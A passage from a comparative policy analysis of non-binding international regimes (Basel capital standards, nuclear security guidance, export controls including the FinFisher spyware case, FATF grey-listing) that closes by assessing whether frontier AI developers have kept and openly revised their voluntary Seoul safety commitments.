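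Prosecutors allege that the managers responded by changing the paperwork. Contracts with customers outside the EU appeared to come from companies elsewhere, while a team in Munich went on developing the software. In 2015 FinFisher signed a contract worth about $5 million to supply Turkey's secret service. The documents named a Bulgarian company as the seller and a nonexistent customs directorate in Ankara as the buyer. The company never applied for a licence. The official responsible for export control was allegedly among those who made these decisions.

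If the allegations are true, the company complied only on paper, since it knew the rule, had someone in charge of following it, and used that knowledge to hide its sales.

In 2017, FinFisher's spyware, FinSpy, turned up in Turkey on a fake version of an opposition campaign website. The case came to light when four non-governmental groups complained that the company had supplied Turkey without a licence. ECCHR, a Berlin legal organisation and one of the four, reports that prosecutors began investigating in 2019, had the company's offices searched in 2020 and later seized its accounts. It says FinFisher stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022, and that prosecutors charged four managers in May 2023.

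The loss was large, but it came years after the sales, and only because activists had traced the software. A manager in 2015 could reasonably have thought that nobody would find out. The controls helped to destroy one company, but there is little sign that they stopped the trade. Members of the European Parliament complained in 2023 that Cyprus, Greece and Bulgaria routinely ignored the EU's rules on spyware exports. The four groups noted that current versions of FinSpy kept appearing in countries such as Egypt and Myanmar.

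### Do allies apply the same list in the same way?

To look for a pattern beyond a single case, Pryor compared what the United States, Britain and Japan sold to China from 1998 to 2015. All three belong to the same export-control groups and restricted some military exports to China, which was also a huge market.

Governments do not publish comparable figures on what they license, so Pryor used customs records. She matched customs codes to control lists and chose eight codes in five groups: encryption, navigation, thermal imaging, chemicals that can be used to make weapons, and telescopic rifle sights. Combined exports to China under these codes rose from $219 million in 1998 to $1.76 billion in 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

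Export trends often differed between the three countries for the same technology, and between technologies for the same country. Most of the trade did not fall after 2010, when disputes between China and its neighbours grew more serious. The exception was sodium cyanide, which is used in gold mining but can also be an ingredient in chemical weapons. United States and Japanese exports of it to China fell as a share of their exports to the world. The Australia Group controls this chemical and has a stronger rule on consultation, but one product is too little evidence to credit that rule with the decline.

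Pryor then tested several explanations for the differences. Countries that depended more on exports did not consistently sell more controlled goods to China, and neither did countries with a larger relevant industry. Military concerns were a somewhat better explanation. The United States and Japan, which saw China as a possible military threat, sold less of the technologies with the most direct military use, while Britain sold relatively more. But the British result is based only on thermal imaging, because Britain treats rifle sights as military goods and publishes no comparable figures for them.

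A more basic weakness of the data is that a customs code covers ordinary goods as well as controlled ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of the goods under the broad code for thermal imaging were likely to need a licence. Sales may also have differed because Chinese buyers wanted different things from each country. The figures therefore show that trade diverged, but not that officials made different decisions.

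Pryor cites a 2004 account by Segal, who found that European and Japanese governments had approved exports of chip-making equipment at least two generations more advanced than the Wassenaar threshold. When the United States blocked or delayed a sale to a Chinese manufacturer, European and Japanese suppliers quickly stepped in. Some Japanese interviewees, however, told Pryor that Japan was stricter than Europe and sometimes than the United States.

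When allies' rules differ, the strictest member may also loosen its own. American makers of thermal cameras complained that buyers could get similar cameras from Europe, Japan and China. In 2009 the United States dropped its licence requirement for certain cameras going to 37 countries. American sales then jumped, and so did those of foreign competitors.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, concluded that export controls cannot completely block the spread of weapons but still make acquiring them harder. A buyer who has to use front companies and second-rate suppliers loses time and money. The controls would have this benefit even if members applied the lists unevenly, but it is very hard to measure because nobody knows what the buyer would otherwise have built.

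### Why do states build export controls?

*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, 2011) examines why a state with little fear of the buyers would adopt export controls even though they cost it sales. One possible answer is American pressure. *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences* argues that US sanctions on a country discourage others from selling it dual-use goods because leaders enforce their export controls more strictly to avoid seeming to undermine American policy, and companies see more risk and cost in the trade.

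China is a good test of this answer because it began outside all four groups and sold things that their members refused to sell. Its promises and laws came in steps, most of them close to an American threat or reward:

| Years | American pressure or reward | China's step |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Sanctions on two companies over missile technology for Pakistan, later lifted | Promised to observe the MTCR guidelines |
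| 1993–94 | New sanctions over missile parts for Pakistan, later lifted | Promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles above the MTCR threshold |
| 1996 | A hold on export loans after a sale of magnets for Pakistan's uranium enrichment | Promised not to help nuclear sites outside IAEA safeguards |
| 1997–98 | Approval for American companies to sell China reactors | Issued its first regulations on nuclear exports |
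| 2000–02 | An offer to waive missile sanctions, then new sanctions in 2001 | Promised, and in 2002 published, missile export rules with a control list |

The timing and wording of China's promises are strong evidence that pressure mattered. Its early promises were often narrow and dealt with the sale that had caused the latest dispute. In return, the United States mostly offered market access, in the form of satellite launches, reactors and loans. This resembles the spread of the Basel accord, except that the United States bargained over each step.

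There is some support for the rival explanation that China's norms changed. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and it did neither in direct exchange for the end of sanctions. Its officials and experts also spent years in arms control talks, and many came to see the spread of weapons as a danger to China too. Its neighbours India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. If sanctions had been the only reason for China's export controls, the controls should have weakened as American leverage declined. Instead, China joined the NSG in 2004 and passed a comprehensive export control law in 2020.

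By then China had another reason to keep its controls, since a working licensing system lets a government withhold goods that other countries need, as China has done with rare earth metals. In the adoption condition, pressure raised L at first, and b later grew large enough to sustain the system without that pressure. American pressure probably explains when China adopted its rules and why it adopted them piecemeal, but not why the rules have lasted.

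China's practice changed less than its laws. The United States kept penalising Chinese companies for missile and chemical sales after 2002. After joining the NSG, whose guidelines rule out reactor sales to countries without full IAEA safeguards, China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan. It said that an agreement made before it joined covered them. Other members objected, but the NSG had no way to stop the sales. The MTCR has never admitted China, which applied in 2004.

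### Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council turned part of this guidance into a legal duty for every country. Investigators had recently exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea with the help of workshops and traders in several countries. Some of these countries belonged to no export-control group and had few laws covering the trade.

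UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard related materials and control their export, transit and transshipment. The resolution is binding because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The export-control groups, by contrast, can only ask non-members to follow their lists.

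The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" controls without defining either word, and it does not adopt the groups' lists. Many countries that needed a list copied the EU's, which combines those of all four groups. The binding text and the voluntary lists therefore depend on each other, much as the amended nuclear convention depends on INFCIRC/225.

A Security Council committee collects states' reports on their laws and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it. It cannot inspect anyone, and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing. Many countries have passed new laws since 2004, but some might have done so anyway, because the United States and the EU were paying for legal and customs training at the same time.

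Resolution 1540 also does not cover conventional arms or spyware, so controls on most of the items on Wassenaar's lists are still voluntary. The 1540 Committee's current mandate runs until November 2032.

### Consensus after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia belongs to the NSG, the MTCR and Wassenaar. Since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, its veto has made it much harder for Wassenaar to add new technology to its control lists. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Russia has blocked several additions. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that Russia has also kept Montenegro out of Wassenaar.

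The groups have continued to make small updates to their lists, and Wassenaar was still briefing outsiders on them in 2025. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia, held its annual meeting in Paris in June 2026. But small updates matter less when members cannot agree on the most important new technologies.

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia from Wassenaar or carry on without it. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so removing a member against its will would be difficult. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, reported on a Washington think tank's analysis of a "Wassenaar minus one", meaning the group without Russia. The think tank also criticised the group for holding only one plenary a year, which is slow for fast-moving technology.

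Governments have mostly acted outside the group instead. In October 2022 the United States, acting alone and under its own law, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important equipment, introduced their own controls in 2023 after talks with Washington, though neither named China in its rules. The American controls would have achieved much less without the Japanese and Dutch ones, because Chinese manufacturers could have bought machines from those countries. These rules concern the sale itself. A later section covers a newer idea, licences that also set security terms for the buyer.

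Quantum computers followed a similar path. From 2023, Spain, France, Britain, Canada and other countries added them to their national lists one after another, starting at the same threshold of 34 working qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). The match suggests that these governments had agreed on a common text but could not get it through Wassenaar. The EU added the items blocked at Wassenaar to its common list in 2025.

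Such arrangements are faster, and no hostile member can veto them. But unlike the larger groups, they have no published guidelines on what outsiders must do to join and no system of denial notices covering all the participants. Each country can also change its rules without asking the others. A small group works only if it includes nearly all the suppliers. This was close to true for the most advanced chip-making machines in 2023, but would not be for software, which many more countries can produce.

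The United States has tried to give other countries a reason to adopt the same kind of export controls, even though no international body has adopted them. When it introduced controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment in September 2024, it waived the licence requirement for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls, so companies there can buy the American products without waiting for a licence.

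## Which design features mattered across the three regimes?

The American licence waiver for countries with equivalent export controls links market access to a country's own rules. All three older regimes have had some link of this kind, and each has combined it differently with peer review and the adoption of guidance into domestic law.

| | Basel capital standards | IAEA recommendations | Export-control groups |
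|---|---|---|---|
| Who the text addresses | Bank supervisors in 28 jurisdictions, though many others copied it | Governments of all IAEA member states | Supplier states in each group |
| How precise the text is | High for the minimum ratio, lower where banks use their own models | High for amounts of material, low for how to guard it | High for the lists of goods, low for which sales to allow |
| Peer review | Public, with grades, since 2012 | Confidential and by invitation, since 1996 | None, though members report refused licences |
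| Market access linkage | Strong but informal, through New York and London | Formal in American supply rules, but weak after delivery | Little among members, strong at times for outsiders such as China |
| Domestic transposition | Nearly complete among members, often late | Uneven | Widespread, with national differences |
| Visible outcome | Weak banks raised their capital ratios | American teams found that about half of the sites they visited met the guidelines | National laws follow the lists, but trade in listed goods varies |

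Outcomes are easiest to see for banks, so part of the contrast in the last row comes from better data, not better results.

### Peer review

The Basel reviews are the best evidence for public grades, since many governments amended their capital rules because of the findings. But the EU kept its exemption for derivatives despite a poor grade.

Peer review also came too late to explain the largest visible effect of the Basel standards. Capital ratios at major banks rose between 1988 and 1996, but the Committee did not begin its reviews until 2012. Investors and foreign supervisors could already check a bank's ratio themselves.

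Outsiders cannot do this with nuclear sites, so peer review could add more there. But the IAEA's confidential reviews put little pressure on governments, whereas grades from INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, are also confidential but affect what plants pay for insurance. Public access to the results seems to matter less than whether someone who reads them can impose a penalty.

### Market access

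The Basel accord is the best supporting case. It probably owed much of its speed to other countries' wish to keep doing business in New York and London. China's early promises on missile and nuclear exports also followed American pressure.

American nuclear supply agreements are the main counterexample. Many of the sites American teams visited fell short of the guidelines. After delivery, the United States had no right to enter the sites and little left to withhold.

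Banks need foreign financial centres every day, so the threat of losing access is constant. A reactor operator depends on its supplier mainly when it needs new fuel. Market access linkage therefore works best when the dependence is continuous and the supplier can see what the other side is doing. The supplier must also stay committed; for example, Basel III was delayed when the United States hesitated.

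### Domestic law

A government can prosecute a company only for breaking a law, so the export-control lists depend on countries writing them into national law, as the German case against the spyware company FinFisher showed. National law also mattered for banks. For example, an American statute required supervisors to act against undercapitalised banks.

But countries can apply the same international list differently, as the long American delay over intrusion software showed. A law's terms may also leave room for evasion, as they did when some German banks understated the risk of their loans.

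Each feature has failed somewhere, which suggests that none is enough by itself. A regime with all three is a rough test of whether they work together.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, combines peer review, market pressure and wide adoption into domestic law. Its members are 37 countries and territories and two regional organisations, according to FATF (2022). It also works with nine regional bodies that apply the same standards. In all, more than 200 jurisdictions, most of them not FATF members, have committed to its forty recommendations, which are still soft law.

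FATF members check one another through *mutual evaluations*, in which a team of experts rates a country in two ways. *Technical compliance* is how well its laws and regulations match each recommendation. *Effectiveness* is how well the system gets results, measured against 11 outcomes such as preventing money laundering in private firms. FATF's reviews therefore cover more than Basel's, which compare only rules.

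A country with too many poor ratings enters talks with FATF. If it makes too little progress, FATF may put it on a public list (Zerden's 2022 book review, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*). Most listed countries go on the *grey list*, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". These countries have promised to fix the problems by agreed dates (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026).

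A country leaves the grey list once it has completed its action plan and inspectors have confirmed this on site. Algeria and Namibia did so in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026).

A separate black list covers Iran, North Korea and Burma. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to have banks examine business with Burma more closely.

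FATF cannot fine anyone, and it does not tell banks to cut off grey-listed countries, but national authorities give its lists some weight. The US Treasury's financial crimes bureau told American institutions in October 2026 that they should consider FATF's position when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The EU goes further and gives the European Commission a mandate to identify high-risk countries itself, according to the Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*.

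### Why banks react to the list

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse explained how the grey list could hurt the countries on it even though it carried no penalties. Regulators require banks to know their customers and to look harder at risky ones, and they fine banks that fail, with fines totaling almost $2 billion in 2021. Banks have to decide for themselves which customers are risky. The customer's country is one of the main things they consider, and the grey list is easy to add to their risk models.

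When FATF lists a country, foreign banks examine its payments more closely, and transfers become slower and more expensive. Some foreign banks leave. The country's own banks then press their government for stricter regulation, which banks rarely do. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) calls this process *unofficial market enforcement* and argues that it works only if the organisation is a credible judge of countries' policies and the countries compete for capital.

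Morse's own cases are mixed. In the Philippines, lending by foreign banks hardly changed when the country first went on the grey list. It fell sharply later, when FATF threatened a harsher listing, and companies that handle remittances from Filipinos abroad campaigned for reform. Turkey changed its laws only after FATF had also threatened to suspend its membership, so market pressure alone does not explain the change.

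### How much does a listing cost?

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure the loss. They collected quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. Missing data reduced the main analysis to 81 countries, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed.

FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and investors may avoid such countries anyway. A fair estimate therefore has to control for other influences on investment. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 candidate variables, built from exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and similar data. To choose among them they used *lasso*, a form of regression that finds the coefficients β that minimise

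(1/n) Σ(y − x′β)² + λ Σ|β|

y is the inflow of capital, x stands for the candidate variables and n is the number of observations. The first term measures how badly the model fits the data. The second penalizes every nonzero coefficient, so variables that explain little drop out. A larger λ removes more of them.

An ordinary lasso might discard a variable that only weakly predicts inflows but strongly predicts listing. Its influence would then look like an effect of the list. Kida and Paetzold avoided this with a three-step version:

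1. They ran a lasso to find the variables that predict capital inflows.
2. They ran another to find the variables that predict grey-listing.
3. They ran an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, controlling for every variable that either lasso had kept.

Grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an estimated 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5. A country that produces $10 billion in a quarter would receive about $760 million less. Foreign direct investment falls by an estimated 3.0 per cent of GDP, portfolio investment (purchases of shares and bonds) by 2.9, and other flows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6.

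This is a very large effect. Only a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a worse quarterly fall in the global financial crisis. The estimate is 7.6 per cent when the event includes three quarters on either side of the announcement, but 4.8 per cent when it includes only one. Grey-listing observations make up only about 0.7 per cent of the data. Money had begun to leave the listed countries a few quarters before the announcement, so some of the later fall may have had the same cause as the listing.

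Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, between a sixth and a third of the earlier estimate. They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When a country came off the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what it had lost, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

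Other studies differ on whether listing has any effect. Kida and Paetzold cite one on tax havens that found little effect, and another in which listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent about as many as before. Lagarda and Verastegui note that results depend on which countries researchers include. Morse's 2019 estimate that bank inflows fell by about 15 per cent used data on ten listed countries. The estimate is no longer statistically significant in a sample with all 47 countries that FATF listed in that period.

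A listing probably reduces inflows, but by much less than 7.6 per cent of GDP. Governments may still respond strongly, because a finance minister who expects the list to deter investors has a reason to change the law, even if that expectation is wrong. The threat could weaken if more governments came to think that a listing costs them little.

### What listed countries changed

Countries responded most clearly by changing their laws. According to Morse, fewer than ten countries had made financing terrorism a crime in 2001. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. By FATF's count, 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations under its forty recommendations by 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012.

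Practice was much worse. The same report gives these results for the countries it had assessed by the end of 2021:

| Area | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Adequate laws on who really owns companies and trusts | 52% |
| Those laws substantially effective | 9% |
| Effective supervision of banks and other firms | 10% |
| Low or moderate effectiveness in preventing money laundering in the private sector | 97% |

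FATF itself complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach. Estate agents, lawyers and accountants do especially badly, while large international banks generally understand their risks and have taken better precautions.

The rules may still have had an effect. Supervision may have been even worse before, and there are no earlier ratings to compare because FATF had only recently begun to rate effectiveness. But the gap between laws and results is wide, and much of what FATF has achieved so far may be compliance on paper. Zerden notes that Morse's book does not test whether the rules reduced money laundering or the financing of terrorism, and that criminals may have moved from banks to cryptocurrencies or informal transfer networks. Morse acknowledges this limitation and calls the question crucial for future research.

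FATF's fifth round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on effectiveness. If the threat of listing can change practice and not just statutes, the ratings should start to show it over the next few years.

### Other explanations

A few powerful states may have been the real cause in all four regimes. The United States played a leading part in each, and its market gave the threats much of their force. *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that member states' interests are politicising FATF's lists. But American control has limits. Zerden reports Morse's finding that at least 18 official US allies have been on the grey list.

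American power is very hard to separate from market access linkage, because the linkage works only if someone powerful controls the market. The best evidence that power matters is that, when American commitment weakened, other governments delayed Basel III, and the steepest fall in nuclear security recorded by NTI's index was in the United States itself.

Prior agreement is another possibility, since governments tend to write rules they already mean to follow. This explanation fits the Basel accord fairly well, because the average major bank was above the 8 per cent minimum before the accord took effect. It fits FATF less well, because most of the countries that passed new laws had no part in writing the recommendations, and many did so only after FATF began listing countries that fell short.

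Crises helped to start these regimes. The Basel accord followed the Latin American debt crisis, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed India's nuclear test. But crises seem to produce agreement more reliably than good rules. The attacks of 11 September 2001 made terrorist financing urgent everywhere, and many countries soon passed laws against it. According to Morse, those laws had large gaps, and strong ones became common only after 2010.

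A lack of administrative capacity explains some of the failures in practice. Over 80 per cent of FATF's own members did well at understanding and responding to their money-laundering risks, against 19 per cent of the countries that belong only to its regional bodies. The poorer countries that left out the most complex Basel rules also lacked capacity. But capacity does not explain the EU's derivatives exemption or the delay to Basel III in the United States. In both cases, governments knew how to comply and chose not to.

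Precise, checkable text may matter more than any of these. In each regime, governments have done best on the parts that an outsider can check from a document, such as a capital ratio, a list of goods or a law against financing terrorists. They have done worse where checking requires judgement about daily conduct, such as whether a bank models its risks honestly or an estate agent asks the right questions. Precision also makes the other features possible, because reviewers cannot grade a vague recommendation fairly and a supplier cannot easily punish someone for breaking it.

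### A tentative ranking

The record gives some support for ranking market access linkage first among the three design features. It was present in the fastest and widest changes, including the spread of the Basel accord, China's export laws and the wave of laws on terrorist financing. Domestic transposition comes next because it lets a government inspect and punish, though the result depends on how hard officials work to enforce the rules. Peer review on its own seems to be the weakest, and mostly corrects the wording of rules. It becomes much more useful when the people who see the findings can act on them, as with INPO's insurer or the banks that read FATF's list. All three features depend on a precise text.

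Four regimes are too few to prove this order. Even if each of the three features is treated as either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations, and adding the five other explanations in the same way makes 256. Governments also do not choose features at random. They tend to add penalties where they already care about the problem, so a regime with strong enforcement may do well for reasons that predate the enforcement.

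Changes within one regime are somewhat better evidence, since much else stays the same. FATF had recommendations and peer review for two decades before it began its current listing system in 2010, and strong laws on terrorist financing spread rapidly afterwards. This comparison is still imperfect, because FATF had used an earlier list in the 2000s and other international bodies were also pressing for such laws.

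The choice of cases probably makes guidance look more effective than it usually is. The Basel accord, the IAEA recommendations, the export-control groups and FATF have all lasted more than 30 years, and researchers study them because they became important. Non-binding texts that governments endorsed and then forgot have left much less of a record.

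## Have frontier AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Researchers began scoring AI companies on their voluntary commitments before anyone knew whether they would last, so the record includes failures as well as successes. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the best test because they had a deadline. Most signatories published the safety framework they had promised, but the leading companies have since loosened theirs, and outsiders can rarely see whether companies follow their frameworks day to day.

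### What the companies promised in Seoul

Besides promising a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, the companies agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give examples of situations they would find intolerable, according to the full text in AGORA. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The companies also agreed to follow current best practices, such as *red-teaming* (having experts attack a model to find dangerous behaviour) and guarding unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.

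The companies kept a good deal of freedom. They may withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society. They may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publicly explain why. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

### Who published, and when

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected and dated every public version of the frameworks. The first versions came out as follows:

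| Period | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (19 September 2023), OpenAI (18 December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| The following summer | Naver (17 June 2024), Magic (2 July 2024) |
| Around the Paris summit | Meta (3 February 2025), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February), xAI (10 February, a draft), Cohere (11 February), Nvidia (17 February) |

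Seven companies published their frameworks within fifteen days, almost certainly because of the deadline. The other five frameworks had come out over the previous sixteen months.

The three earliest frameworks predate the commitments, although Google DeepMind published only four days before the summit, perhaps with the summit in mind. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, so the governments in Seoul were spreading an existing practice. Magic is a doubtful case because it published seven months before the UK government added later signatories to its list.

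That leaves eight companies that may have published their first framework because of the commitments. Some of them might have published one anyway, since EU duties for makers of general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025. For those companies, the commitments' deadline probably brought publication forward by some months.

By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by December 2025 had published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had none: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM and Samsung are in neither METR's 12 nor these six. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026.

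Two large Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither signed in Seoul nor published a framework. All 12 published frameworks come from signatories, which is some evidence that signing mattered, but companies willing to publish were also more likely to sign.

The three Chinese signatories without a framework may have had less reason to write one because Chinese rules already require companies to register public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to test models before release and throughout their life. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves, but has not published the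 results.

Publishing a framework is a low bar, and the 12 that METR reviewed differed considerably. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a model's release, and eight gave conditions for halting its development. Only six had all three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimating risk, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the promise. Omitting conditions for halting is harder to excuse, because the promise to stop was the most demanding part of the commitments.

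### How strong are the frameworks?

Four research teams have tried to judge how well companies keep voluntary commitments. All four work mainly from public documents, so they treat anything a company doesn't disclose as not done.

Stelling and colleagues, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and firm promises ("we will") scored higher than vague ones ("we may consider"). One or two researchers proposed the scores and two others reviewed them.

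Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. No company had a real process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already thought of. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it was willing to accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore do much better without new research, by adopting what a competitor had already promised.

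A company can score low without having broken its Seoul commitments, because the criteria are much more demanding than the Seoul text. The scorers were also not entirely independent. Three of them had helped write the paper that the criteria come from, and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is, so a company could score well even if it set a threshold so high that no model would ever cross it.

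xAI's record shows how far a framework can be from practice. Stelling and colleagues report that the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document on a model's abilities and risks, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. The draft framework had contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of its hacking ability. When xAI published the final version the next month, it had removed those thresholds.

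### Do companies do what they promise?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at conduct more directly. The commitments they studied were made to one government, but they overlap heavily with the best practices in the Seoul text. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

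Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company runs a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent.

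The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies fit 17.) Anthropic was the only company with public evidence of an insider-threat programme.

This result is less damning than it looks. Companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements private, and a firm that protects its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. Some of the 16 companies, such as Palantir and Salesforce, are not mainly model developers. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three requirements on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping an attacker.

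Scores can also be too high. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because those without image or audio models passed automatically. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if they undermined the same goal elsewhere. Meta, for example, scored on child protection for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

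The study cannot show that companies changed their behaviour, because it covers what they had disclosed by the end of 2024 but not what they were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that readers can tell what the commitment changed.

### How the frameworks have changed

Companies revise their frameworks often, and the Seoul text allows this if they explain the changes. To test how much a reader could learn from these explanations, Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies and traced 710 individual commitments. Zhu counted a change as *material* if it affected how strongly the commitment bound the company, what it covered, who had to act, when it applied, what the company would disclose or what would follow.

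Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would know about each material change. A change was *announced* if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was *partially announced* if the account named the topic without explaining what had happened to it, and *silent* if the account left it out. Zhu calculated two rates:

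strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

xAI gave no account of any of its revisions, so the rates cover eight revisions by the other six companies. These contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate is therefore 252/392, or 64 per cent, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30 per cent.

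| Company and date | Earlier version | Later version | The company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause training or delay release if safeguards lag behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | Silent |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to allow outside research and government access | A discretionary clause on outside evaluation | Silent |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI research that gave doubled progress as an example | The same threshold without a number | Partial: definitions "sharpened" |
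| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Partial: "adjusting" the schedule |
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down | Announced |
| xAI, June 2026 | A model must lie less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK | A general test of acceptable risk | No account |

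Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments that the companies added. Including them lowers the share to just under half. Zhu classed any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, and excluding those changes lowers the 75 per cent to 70.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict measure, readers could not identify 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the figures were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Companies usually mentioned the topic of a weakened commitment, but often did not make clear that they had weakened it.

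The study's main weakness is its coding. Zhu used Claude to help with the first round and to check the results, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose own framework is in the sample. Agreement between coders was high on whether a change was material, but too low by the usual standard on how fully a company had announced it. Zhu's count also depends on how finely the text is divided. If each section of a framework counts as one unit, the strict rate is 49 per cent and the lenient rate is 20 per cent.

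These rates exclude five of Anthropic's revisions because the company published a marked-up copy of each, showing every edit. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in February 2026, which made 86 material changes.

xAI most clearly failed to keep the Seoul promise. It revised its framework four times, and Zhu found no public explanation for the changes. The other companies explained their revisions. The promise requires only openness and reasons, so a company can keep it with a general statement, even if readers have to compare the old and new versions line by line to learn what changed.

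### The widest assessment

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than commitments. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.

| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published? | Grade (score) |
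|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F (0.33) |

Signing alone predicts little about a company's score. Alibaba, which did not sign, scored almost the same as Z.ai and higher than xAI and Mistral. Companies that published a framework got better grades, except for xAI, but the frameworks are one of the six areas that the experts graded, so the two measures overlap.

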